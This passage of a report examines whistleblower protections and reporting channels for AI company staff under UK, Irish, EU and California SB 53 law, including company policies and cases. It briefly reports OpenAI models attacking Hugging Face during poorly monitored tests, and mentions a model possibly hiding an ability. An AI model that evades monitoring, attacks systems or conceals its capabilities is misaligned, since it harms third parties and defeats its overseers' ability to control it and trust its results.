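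The government also asks who should have protection. British law covers agency workers and trainees, but the Court of Appeal has confirmed that it does not cover job applicants outside the health service. The whistleblowing charity Protect called the ruling disappointing. Withers' *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026) lists the government's four criteria for adding a group: how likely its members are to encounter wrongdoing, how important it is that they report it, how vulnerable they are to retaliation, and whether they have other routes. The government thinks some self-employed people have a stronger case than volunteers. A freelance red-teamer would do well on all four criteria, since her job is to find dangers and the company can stop hiring her.

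British employers generally have no duty to adopt a whistleblowing policy or to answer a report. The government may do no more than improve its guidance, or it may require employers to have effective procedures, explain them to staff and follow up on reports. That duty would apply to private employers with at least 50 employees, and those that ignored it would face civil rather than criminal penalties. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026) adds that the rules could follow Ireland's version of the Directive, which sets deadlines for replies, or the looser rules for British banks. An AI start-up with a powerful model could have too few staff to come under the duty.

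The government may also make it easier for staff who distrust their managers to go to a regulator, by dropping the requirement that their reports be substantially true. It may extend the deadline for seeking interim relief from seven days to fourteen. Interim relief is an order that can keep a dismissed employee's pay going until the case ends. The government sees no need for a new Office of the Whistleblower and would prefer an AI-assisted tool that helps people find the right regulator. A proposed reward scheme at the Serious Fraud Office would cover only economic crime, so an employee who warned about a dangerous model would get no reward unless the company had also committed fraud.

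In *A consultation on whistleblowing law has today been announced by the Government*, Protect welcomed the government's promise of a consultation and said that more than 70 per cent of people who contact its advice line report having suffered for speaking up, though people without problems have less reason to call. The government expects to respond to the consultation in 2027, according to Littler Mendelson's *UK Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform* (2026), so any new law is probably some way off.

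### An American in London or Dublin

Suppose an American safety evaluator moves from her company's San Francisco headquarters to its London office. Her contract still specifies California law and requires arbitration. She finds that a new model can give amateurs expert-level help making a nerve agent. The company publishes her results accurately, releases the model anyway, and fires her for objecting.

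She lives and works in London, so British law almost certainly protects her whatever her nationality, and neither the choice of California law nor the arbitration clause can stop her from bringing a claim in an employment tribunal. Her objection was a qualifying disclosure if she reasonably believed that the release was likely to endanger people. If a London subsidiary employs her but managers in San Francisco made the decision, she could safely have written to them, because the law also allows reports to whoever is responsible for the problem. She has only seven days to apply for interim relief, and she may never have heard of it.

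She would have to be more careful about reporting outside the company. The government's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and might understand her results best, but she should first check whether it is a prescribed person. If it is not, her report must meet the stricter conditions that apply to reports to the press. The same is true of reports to the EU's AI Office.

If she had moved to Dublin instead, the Directive would protect her for reporting to the AI Office that the company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act would protect her even if the release broke no rule, because it covers danger to any individual's health or safety. The court would presume that her dismissal was retaliation, but compensation for it would normally be limited to five years' pay. These rules may change. *Whistleblowers to be asked to share their views* (Loughlin,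 2026) reports that Ireland is reviewing how its law works in practice and will ask whistleblowers for their views.

If she had stayed in San Francisco, she could still have sent her results to the AI Office. But the Directive protects only people whose working relationship is governed by EU law, and a week of meetings in the Dublin office would not have qualified her. Neither of California's whistleblower sections would have covered her report either, so she would have had to rely on the company never finding out who sent it.

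## What must an anonymous reporting channel do in practice?

Section 1107.1(e) of California's Labor Code requires large frontier developers to give covered employees, whose jobs involve the risk of critical safety incidents, a way to report concerns inside the company without giving their names. The text, which FindLaw reproduces, is three sentences long and leaves most of the design to the company. It contains five requirements:

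- The company must provide a "reasonable internal process". The act does not define "reasonable".
- A covered employee must be able to use the process anonymously if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a danger or violation of the kinds SB 53 covers.
- Every month, the company must update her on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken.
- At least once a quarter, it must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors.
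- If she has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the duty to share does not apply to that person.

The section sets no deadline for acknowledging a report or finishing an investigation. It does not expressly require an investigation, but the monthly updates it requires on the investigation imply one. It also does not specify when the updates may stop, though a company will presumably stop them once it has closed the case and told the employee what it did.

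Greenberg Traurig describes the quarterly duty as sharing summaries, but the section refers to the disclosures and responses themselves. Summaries would protect the employee better, because a dozen senior people would not read her own words, but whoever wrote the summaries could play down her concern. A company could instead share the full report with identifying details removed, though a court might not accept that.

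The exception for accused officers is narrow. The company does not have to show them the report, but it is not forbidden to, though a process that did so would be hard to call reasonable. Their close colleagues on the executive team still receive it. The exception also applies only if the report makes an accusation, so if an employee describes an officer's decision without calling it wrong, her report may still appear in his quarterly papers.

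### Sending updates to someone unknown

The monthly update requires a two-way channel. An unsigned letter would be anonymous, but the company could not reply to it. The section refers to accusations that an employee makes in a "disclosure or response", which suggests that legislators expected employees to write back.

A common solution is a web portal run by an outside vendor, which works like this:

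1. The employee opens the portal on her own device and writes her report without entering a name or email address.
2. The portal gives her a random case number, and she chooses a passphrase.
3. The vendor passes the report to the people at the company who handle such reports.
4. They post questions and updates to the case.
5. She comes back, enters the case number and passphrase, reads the messages and answers them.

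She needs the passphrase because other people will see the case number, for instance in the board's papers, and could otherwise use it to read her messages or pretend to be her. A well-designed portal stores only a hash of the passphrase, a scrambled version that cannot practically be reversed if the passphrase is strong. If she forgets the passphrase, the vendor cannot safely reset it because it cannot check that she wrote the report, so she would have to file a new one.

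The portal can't notify an anonymous whistleblower of a new message unless she leaves an address, so the company should tell her at the start when it will post each update. If she never returns to read the updates, the company has probably still met its duty by posting them.

An employee can also report anonymously by calling a telephone operator who gives her a case number, opening an email account for a single report, or having her own lawyer pass messages in both directions. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, recommend that a government office for AI whistleblowers accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, and a company could offer both.

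Limiting the channel to covered employees makes anonymity harder. If staff have to log in with their company accounts to prove they are covered, the company can record who they are. The company could instead give all covered employees the same link, but the link would soon spread. The simplest solution is to let everyone use the channel. Employees who are not covered can already report violations of law under section 1102.5, and the company would not have to decide in advance who is covered.

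### One report from start to finish

In an invented example, a safety evaluator at a large frontier developer with 2,000 employees finds that a new model can guide an amateur through a difficult step in making a nerve agent. At a meeting on 24 February, the vice president for research, an officer of the company, says that the public summary of the tests will leave this result out. On the evening of 2 March, the evaluator uses her own phone to report both the result and the planned omission through the portal.

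On 3 March, the head of internal audit and an outside lawyer read the report and triaged it, deciding how urgent it was, who should investigate and who must not see it. They took the vice president off the distribution list and asked the board member who chairs the audit committee to delay the model's release. SB 53 does not require a delay, so if the company had refused, it could have released the model weeks before the first update was due.

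They appoint an investigator from another department who understands such tests. On 5 March, she asks through the portal which version of the model the evaluator used. The evaluator answers three days later, and receives these updates:

- On 2 April, the company tells her that the investigation is open, that it has preserved the test records and that it has delayed the release.
- On 2 May, it tells her that an outside laboratory is repeating the test and that the investigator has interviewed everyone who worked on the summary.
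- On 2 June, it tells her that the laboratory obtained the same result, that the company has corrected the summary and added safeguards, and that it is still examining the vice president's conduct.

The board meets at the end of March, when there is little to discuss except the report itself, and again at the end of June. This is how much each person learns:

| Person | What they see |
|---|---|
| The vendor's staff | Nothing they can read, if the portal encrypts reports for the company alone |
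| Head of internal audit and outside lawyer | The full report and all messages |
| Investigator | The facts she needs, and the evaluator's answers to her questions |
| Employees she interviews | That the company is reviewing the tests, but not that anyone complained |
| Officers and directors other than the vice president | The report and the responses, each quarter |
| The vice president | Nothing until the investigator puts the accusation to him |
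| The evaluator | The questions and the monthly updates |

The investigator must eventually ask the vice president for his side. Once she asks what he said on 24 February, he will know that the complaint came from someone who was at the meeting or heard about it from an attendee. She can hide this a little by asking about several meetings.

The evaluator can use the updates to judge whether she needs to go further. If the company had told her on 2 April only that the matter was under review, and the release was a week away, she could have gone straight to the Attorney General. SB 53 does not require her to use the internal channel first or wait for an internal review to finish.

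### How a company can work out who wrote a report

LawAI expects that companies can probably identify people who use these channels, especially if only covered employees have access. Even a portal that works perfectly may not prevent this, because the report itself contains facts that few people knew.

In the example, the company could narrow down who sent the report by comparing it with the list of covered employees, the log of who opened the test results, and the calendar invitation for the meeting. It could also rule out the vice president and an evaluator who was on a flight without internet access when the report arrived.

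| People who remain after each step | Channel for covered employees only | Channel for all staff |
|---|---|---|
| Could use the channel | 300 | 2,000 |
| Had permission to open the test results | 70 | 110 |
| Opened them before 2 March | 26 | 38 |
| Attended the meeting | 11 | 15 |
| Are neither the vice president nor the evaluator on the flight | 9 | 13 |

Opening the channel to everyone adds only four possible authors here. The details in the report narrow down who wrote it far more than the rule about who may use the channel does.

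Without other evidence, the company would give each of the nine about an 11 per cent chance of having written the report. The evaluator, however, had objected during the meeting. If this makes her five times as likely to be the author as each of the other eight, her chance rises to 5 in 13 (38 per cent). The company might then compare the report's vocabulary, punctuation and sentence length with messages the nine have written at work. If that multiplies her odds relative to each colleague by another four, and the two clues are independent, her chance becomes 20 in 28 (about 71 per cent). A manager who punished her on that basis would still have a 29 per cent chance of punishing the wrong person.

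She could have made herself harder to find. If she had left out the meeting, 24 people would have remained as possible sources, but the company would not have learned why the summary was wrong. An attached file can contain her user name or an invisible mark unique to her copy, so describing where the company can find the document is safer. Rewriting the report with a chatbot could disguise her style, but using her employer's model on a work account would leave a record of the draft. The portal can help by delivering reports after a random delay, so that nobody can compare the submission time with people's whereabouts.

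In a two-way channel, each answer can make the reporter easier to identify. When the investigator asked which version of the model the evaluator had used, a truthful answer might have pointed to only four people. A good investigator would check the company's records first and ask the reporter only for what is missing. A reporter can also start by describing only the danger, then decide whether to describe the meeting after seeing the first questions.

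### Can a company look for the reporter?

LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify who made a report. A company might therefore argue that it can search its own logs, as long as it does not punish anyone it identifies.

The company must provide a process through which an employee "may anonymously disclose" information. She has a good argument that it fails to do so if it routinely works out who wrote each report, even if it promises anonymity. Courts must interpret the act liberally, so a judge could well decide that deliberately trying to identify her violates section 1107.1(e). The argument is weaker if the company identifies her by accident or while investigating something else, such as the theft of a confidential file.

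A search for the whistleblower can also hurt the company in a later retaliation case. An employee who used an anonymous channel normally has trouble proving that her managers knew she had complained. Records of a search that ended with her name on a list of nine names would be strong evidence that they knew. A company's lawyers might therefore advise against a search even if they think it is legal.

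Stopping a search before it succeeds is harder. Section 1107.1(h) lets a covered employee ask a court for an injunction, but she would first have to find out about the search, and a lawsuit might reveal her identity. Another covered employee might be able to ask instead, since the section does not limit injunctions to the person who made the report. The million-dollar civil penalties in SB 53 do not directly cover the channel. LegiScan's *CA SB53* reproduces the penalty clause, which lists failures involving published documents, false statements, incident reports and the company's own safety framework. But if a company makes promises about its anonymous channel in that framework and then breaks them, the Attorney General could argue that the clause applies.

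A company that wants staff to trust its channel can promise in writing not to try to identify anyone who uses it. It would probably want an exception for reports that threaten violence, and should specify who can approve an exception.

### How the European Union's rules differ

The EU's Whistleblower Directive (*Directive (EU) 2019/1937*) sets much more detailed rules for internal channels. They apply to private employers with at least 50 workers, and to some smaller ones in fields such as finance.

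| | SB 53 | EU Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous reports | The company must accept them | Each member state decides |
| First reply | An update within a month | Acknowledgment within seven days |
| Later replies | Every month | Feedback within three months of the acknowledgment |
| Content of replies | Status of the investigation and actions taken | Actions taken or planned, and the reasons for them |
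| Who handles reports | Not specified | An impartial person or department |
| Confidentiality | No express duty | The company must protect the reporter's identity |
| Reports to senior management | At least quarterly | No equivalent duty |

By early June, the evaluator in California had received three updates. Under the Directive, she would have been entitled to an acknowledgment by 9 March and one substantive reply by about 9 June. "We reviewed the matter and closed the case" might satisfy SB 53, but the Directive would also require the company to give its reasons.

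The two laws also protect identity differently. California gives employees a right to anonymity, while the Directive guarantees confidentiality. Under the Directive, a few authorised people may know who reported, but they must not tell anyone else without the reporter's consent, except where the law requires it. The duty also covers any information from which others could deduce her identity. If the head of audit in the example told the vice president that the reporter had attended the meeting, he could break the EU rule without naming her. Confidentiality also makes an investigation easier, because the investigator can telephone the reporter. Luskin criticises SB 53 for requiring anonymity inside the company without a matching duty of confidentiality. Under SB 53, an employee who gives her name to the channel, or whose name comes out, has no express right to have it kept from her managers.

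An employee who reports anonymously in the EU and is later identified still has the Directive's protection against retaliation if she met its ordinary conditions.

A company with staff in San Francisco and Dublin could run one channel that follows the stricter rule on each point, but it would have to be careful about what it sends to the board. SB 53 requires it to share disclosures with officers and directors, while the Directive restricts who can see anything that might identify the reporter. Sending every report in full to the whole board might comply with the law in California but break it in Ireland. The company could avoid this by removing identifying details from EU staff's reports.

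### What makes a process reasonable, and who should run it

A process that doesn't let employees report anonymously, or never sends updates, fails section 1107.1(e). The word "reasonable" matters in less obvious cases. A channel might exist only as a link on page 40 of a handbook, or send every report about a model to the manager responsible for that model. An employee could argue that neither is reasonable because few people would find the first or dare to use the second. The company could reply that "reasonable" also limits what the law can require, and that no process can guarantee that a colleague won't guess who wrote a report.

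LawAI thinks the act should have been more specific, and worries about channels run by in-house lawyers or by an executive whom a report might accuse. In-house lawyers owe their duty to the company, not to the person reporting, but they will probably still run many of these channels. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a checklist for general counsel (the heads of companies' legal departments), lists setting up the internal reporting process as one of their tasks.

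The safety team understands the reports best, but its members are often friends, rivals or subordinates of the people involved. Human resources staff have experience with complaints but may not recognise a dangerous test result. An outside firm is more independent, though it depends on the company for its fees. It would also hold highly sensitive material, since a report that a model helps with nerve agents might describe how it does so.

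A sensible arrangement is to have an outside vendor run the portal, someone who answers to independent directors control the cases, and a technically qualified person from another team investigate. The written report should describe the danger but omit the instructions, which the investigator can find in the company's secure records. A start-up that has only just passed $500 million in revenue may have no suitable person outside the team concerned, and would then need to hire an outside expert.

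### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege gives companies another reason to put lawyers in charge. It lets a client keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if their purpose is legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege belongs to the company, so only the company can waive it.

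If the evaluator in the example later sued over her dismissal, the company might therefore refuse to hand over the investigator's interview notes or the lawyer's conclusions. But it could not hide the underlying facts, because the test results existed before any lawyer became involved and witnesses could still testify about what the vice president said at the meeting. In *Wellpoint Health Networks v. Superior Court* (1997), a California Court of Appeal also held that an employer cannot use its investigation as a defence while keeping the investigation secret.

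The company has a reason to keep its monthly updates short, because a court might decide that it has given up attorney-client privilege if it sends its lawyer's conclusions to an unknown person. But it can tell her that it has repeated the test and delayed the release without revealing legal advice, and this is what SB 53 requires. A company that used privilege to justify updates with no information would have a weak case.

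An employee may assume that a lawyer who answers her through the portal is there to help her. In an ordinary interview, company lawyers usually explain that they represent only the company, and a portal should give the same warning before she writes anything. If she wants confidential advice, she needs her own lawyer, because she would hold the privilege that protects their communications.

### The Attorney General's hotline

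Employees who do not trust the company's channel can call California's whistleblower hotline, which long predates SB 53. A notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations lists the number as 1-800-952-5225. The Attorney General runs the hotline to take reports of legal violations and breaches of companies' duties to shareholders, investors and employees. SB 53 lets covered employees also use it to report dangers from catastrophic risks. The state does not appear to have created a separate line for AI workers.

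Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7* requires the Attorney General to refer a whistleblower's call to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. That works well for a complaint about unpaid wages, which the Labor Commissioner handles. It's less clear who should receive a warning about a dangerous model when no law has been broken. LawAI points out that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make companies change their behaviour, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

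The state's hotline has a limited confidentiality requirement, although LawAI writes that the state's channels have no requirements for anonymity or confidentiality. During the "initial review", the Attorney General or the agency that receives the call must keep the identities of the caller and her employer confidential, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*. The law does not specify how long the initial review lasts or expressly protect her name afterwards. California's Evidence Code can help by letting an agency refuse to name an informer who reported a violation of law if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the need for disclosure. An employee who reported only a danger would have to rely on a more general rule about official information.

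SB 53 lets the Attorney General pass covered employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Before doing so, he must strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the provision does not mention the risk to the employee. An employee who wants to remain anonymous would be safer not giving her name at all. She could perhaps have a lawyer call for her, so that investigators can still reach her with questions through the lawyer.

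A whistleblower's report is of little use if nobody who receives it understands it. Ganz and Koch wrote that the California Attorney General's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. Attorney General Rob Bonta has since sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, and called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

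LawAI had warned that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. Bonta's claims rely on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which lets the state act against serious harm to the community. If the court accepts the nuisance claim, his office will have a better basis for acting on employees' warnings about unsafe tests. But the case concerns an attack that had already happened, so it may not settle what he can do about a danger an employee only predicts.

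### The annual reports from 2027

From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must report each year to the legislature and the governor on the disclosures from covered employees that the office has reviewed. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the information to be anonymised and aggregated across cases. The report must leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality, a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

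These rules may leave the Attorney General little to publish in the first years. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, a company could infer even from a line such as "one report concerned biological weapons" that someone on a small team had gone to the state. The Attorney General could combine several years of reports or use broader categories, but the legislature would then learn less about what employees fear.

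The numbers will also be difficult to interpret. A year with two reports might mean that companies dealt with most concerns themselves, or that employees did not trust the hotline. Knowing whether employees made 50 internal reports that year or none would help to distinguish these explanations. SB 53 requires companies to share internal reports with their own officers and directors, but not to tell the state or the public how many they receive.

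## What reporting channels do AI companies have, and how have they been used?

OpenAI has published its whistleblowing policy in full. Anthropic has published one that covers only breaches of its own safety framework. Google, Meta and xAI keep most of their rules private, so outsiders know them mainly from codes of conduct and survey answers.

### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI (2026) issued its Raising Concerns Policy on 12 January. The policy covers everyone who provides services to the company, including the contractors whom SB 53 leaves out. Anyone covered can raise concerns with a manager, human resources, the legal department or the Compliance team. They can also report anonymously through the Integrity Line, which accepts written and spoken reports. According to the policy, OpenAI cannot see metadata that would identify anonymous reporters, but Compliance can still send them questions.

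OpenAI's policy treats misconduct and AI safety concerns differently. Misconduct means a violation of law or company policy, or a workplace health and safety risk. OpenAI investigates it, aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. An AI safety concern is a good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Compliance reviews it with subject experts and may pass it to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The review aims to establish whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, it is not a formal investigation.

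The policy may therefore offer less to an evaluator who reports a dangerous model than to a colleague who reports expense fraud. The two deadlines appear only in the part on misconduct. For safety concerns, the policy promises only to tell her when the review is over, whereas SB 53 requires monthly updates on the reports it covers. She could report her concern as misconduct if someone had intentionally broken a safety policy. But the reporting policy lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's published safety framework, as a safety concern, so she can't be sure which procedure would apply.

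The policy also defines good faith as a "reasonable belief", which is stricter than the honest belief that SB 53 requires for using the anonymous channel.

OpenAI's policy lets staff report to any outside authority without telling the company first, and it names the California Attorney General's hotline. It lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and only its appendix for the European Union mentions that the law sometimes protects people who go public. In a statement published with the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that its confidentiality agreements still bar current and former staff from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

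### Anthropic's policy

*Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an assessment by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), describes the version of the whistleblowing policy that Anthropic published in December 2025. The policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic handles other violations under policies that it had not published at the time. Employees and board members can report under the policy, and outside research partners apparently can too. A vendor called NAVEX runs the system for anonymous reports.

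Reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was co-founder Jared Kaplan. Reports about him go to the company's president. The officer knows the framework well but may have taken part in the decision an employee is complaining about.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels, an alert system for emergencies involving harmful use and a forum for suggesting safety improvements. The anonymous channel is specifically for breaches of the framework. It doesn't cover a researcher's concern that the framework itself allows something dangerous, and it covers less each time Anthropic relaxes its commitments. In 2026, version 3.0 of the framework weakened the company's promise to pause development, so an employee who thinks Anthropic should now pause may have no breach to report, only a disagreement with its policy.

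### How the companies compare

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, rated the whistleblowing policies of nine companies in its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). It scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn mostly from an international standard, business guidelines and the EU's Whistleblower Directive. It used published documents and the companies' survey answers, and gave a 0 where it had no information. An earlier edition, its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), used a very similar list.

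Numbers in the table are the institute's July 2026 scores out of 10 unless the row gives another date. The table omits Microsoft, which the institute does not rate.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published? | Yes | Only for breaches of its safety framework | Code of conduct only | Code of conduct and harassment policy | No |
| Who may report | Everyone who works for the company, including contractors | Employees and board members, apparently also research partners | 10 | 10 | 0 |
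| Anonymous reports with replies | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Who receives safety reports | Compliance | Responsible Scaling Officer | 8 for impartiality | 3 for impartiality | 3 for impartiality |
| Feedback within three months | Within 30 days for misconduct, no deadline for safety concerns | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Board access, or a separate channel for reports about executives | Compliance may involve a board committee | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
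| Promise not to retaliate | Yes | Yes | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Non-disparagement terms | Dropped from standard exit papers in 2024 | Renounced in severance agreements in 2024 | 9 for its exceptions | 0 | 0 |
| Overall score, late 2025 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Overall score, July 2026 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The top three scores are too close to rank the companies. The institute gave OpenAI 0 for two-way anonymous reporting, although OpenAI's policy describes such a channel. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6, level with Google. Google's and Meta's scores on the same item also fell from 10 to 0 within eight months. It seems more likely that the institute changed how it read the evidence than that both companies closed their channels.

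xAI's zeros mostly reflect missing information. Its staff may have protections that outsiders can't see, though an employee deciding whether to report can't rely on a rule she has never read either.

Meta's overall score more than doubled, but the institute based it partly on the company's own survey answers. Meta's conduct has been less encouraging. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, wrote a memoir about the company, Meta enforced a non-disparagement agreement she had signed on leaving. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage Meta, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Her lawyer says he may not promote it either. Her case was not about AI safety, but it would probably influence a Meta researcher thinking of speaking publicly more than the company's score of 10 out of 10 for banning retaliation.

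A panel of seven experts separately graded each company's governance as a whole, including its record with employees who speak up. Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. The grades were based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, before the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.

### The campaign for publication

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit based in Germany, started a campaign called Publish Your Policies in July 2025. More than 35 signatories joined, including academics, lawyers and former employees of AI companies. *AI Companies*, the campaign's open call, argues that publishing a whistleblowing policy would let staff and outsiders find its weaknesses before anyone has to depend on it, and that such policies contain no trade secrets.

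AIWI rates companies on how much they disclose about their whistleblowing policies, not on how good the policies are. A company is at level 0 if it discloses only that it has a policy. It reaches level 1 by publishing the policy, including who may use it, who investigates and how long that takes. Level 2 requires evidence of results, such as the number of reports, complaints of retaliation and the share of whistleblowers who later left the company. No AI company has reached level 2. Anthropic came closest by promising to monitor compliance with its policy through internal and external reviews, but it did not commit to publishing the findings.

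The Information reported in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that an unnamed company responded to the campaign by sending AIWI a cease-and-desist letter. OpenAI instead discussed AIWI's criticisms with it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the January policy at least partly follows 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI acknowledges that OpenAI said it was already revising the policy, so it is hard to know how much the campaign contributed. OpenAI had also published the first version of the policy in October 2024, before the campaign began.

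In one of the changes, OpenAI made Compliance responsible for coordinating reports. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had objected that the company's channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend it against a whistleblower. AIWI still finds it unclear how independent Compliance is of the lawyers and executives, and notes that the policy gives no information about appeals.

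AIWI also compared the policy with SB 53. The policy does not mention monthly updates, quarterly reports to officers and directors, an annual notice of employees' rights or a separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this anyway, but an employee who has read only the policy would not know what to expect.

Even a generous policy may not give employees rights they can enforce. AIWI warns that a company's promise not to retaliate may not override the at-will terms common in American employment contracts. For example, OpenAI promises not to punish contractors who report safety concerns, but a contractor might have no grounds to sue if the company broke that promise.

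### What the companies wanted from SB 53

Companies that invite staff to raise concerns have also tried to limit legal protections for those staff. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against bills containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. However, Anthropic publicly endorsed SB 53 in September 2025.

The most detailed account of the lobbying is a December 2025 investigation by the San Francisco Public Press. Its reporter, Jason Winshell, discussed it on local radio in March 2026, in *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (Khalid, 2026). Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that AI companies had pressed Senator Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought some of this concern was legitimate,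 saying that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly.

The newspaper could not find out who had asked for the late changes that restricted protection to covered employees. It requested the legislature's records and received letters to committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. A spokesman confirmed that the senator had talked with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance".

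The Public Press also compared SB 53 with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways, and found that SB 53 protected fewer workers in narrower circumstances, which seems right. But covered employees can warn of a catastrophic risk before anyone is hurt, so the newspaper went too far when it concluded that SB 53 generally protects employees only after harm has occurred. It relied on the act's list of critical safety incidents, most of which do require harm, but that list helps determine which employees are covered, not what they may report. The investigation shows how the law came to be narrow, but it was published before SB 53 took effect and did not examine whether anyone had used the law or the companies' channels.

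### What is known about use

Anthropic once gave some informal information about the use of its channel in a review with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, but otherwise almost nothing is public about how AI companies' channels have been used. Companies in some other industries disclose more. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 per cent published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

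Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know of their company's system or did not understand it. One respondent to its survey felt uncomfortable asking about the procedure. Another expected a report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers would automatically learn if someone took whistleblowing training. These remarks show that some employees distrust the channels, and a company could use an anonymous survey to find out how many. The Future of Life Institute suggests, as good practice, that at least 70 per cent of staff agree they can raise safety concerns without fear.

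### The warnings at OpenAI

Two OpenAI employees raised a concern months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of the New York Times report of 29 September, describes emails the Times had seen. The employees told top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

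OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company took such concerns seriously, had internal channels for reporting them, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security. But these employees had already reached people with the power to act. OpenAI's policy recommends this approach because the company believes staff can often best discuss safety concerns in the normal course of business.

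It is not publicly known whether they also used the Integrity Line. If they had, Compliance would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. Compliance could easily have answered yes and closed the matter, since the executives had read the warning and chosen to keep to the schedule. The concern could have gone to the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI's leaders can overrule that group. The board's committee could have challenged the executives, but under the policy, Compliance decides whether the committee hears of a concern.

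SB 53 might have made more difference, because it requires a large developer to share reports from its anonymous channel with directors every quarter, regardless of Compliance's view of them. The employees would have had to qualify as covered employees and describe either a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, such as a failure to follow the company's framework. If they had reported this early in 2026, the directors would probably have known about the poor monitoring before July, though they might still have sided with the executives.

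The employees could also have gone to the Attorney General, who later sued OpenAI over its failure to monitor these tests. Instead, the public learned of their warning from a newspaper after the attack. The employees were not authorised to speak to reporters, and neither OpenAI's policy nor SB 53 would protect them for doing so.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. According to Lau and colleagues, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that improves itself.

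It is not publicly known whether he first tried an internal channel. Anthropic's anonymous channel would probably not have helped him much, because he objected to the company's whole strategy. That strategy broke no promise in the company's framework, and the officer receiving his report could not have changed it alone. SB 53 would not have helped much either, because a pretraining researcher may not be a covered employee, and a general warning about the race to superintelligence is not specific enough to meet the act's test.

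Coxon's resignation drew wide attention to his post, and within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Lau and colleagues report both events but don't claim that the first caused the second. Resigning does little to help an employee who wants a particular test repeated, because she loses her access to the evidence and her say in the decision.

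### Help from outside

An employee who does not trust her company's channel can get advice before she reports anything. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer, who can work out which laws protect her and read her confidentiality and equity agreements. It also cites the National Whistleblower Center, which generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's lawyers. That advice is harder to follow in AI than in finance. An employee with evidence of securities fraud can take it to the SEC, but one who knows of a dangerous but lawful model may find that only her company can fix the problem quickly.

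Several organisations offer support:

- AIWI's Contact Hub connects employees with specialised nonprofits and with lawyers who work without charge.
- Its Defense Grants for AI Whistleblowers give financial support.
- Its Third Opinion service lets an employee put questions anonymously to independent experts, whom she and AIWI choose together.
- The Signals Network runs a protection programme for whistleblowers and has represented people in prominent technology cases.
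- Psst.org, another nonprofit, supports whistleblowers in the technology industry.

Third Opinion is meant for people who are not yet sure they have anything to report. An evaluator might ask whether a pattern in test results usually means that a model is hiding an ability or that the test is faulty. If an expert finds the pattern alarming, the evaluator can better argue that she had reasonable cause for her belief, and if the expert gives a harmless explanation, the evaluator avoids making a mistaken report.

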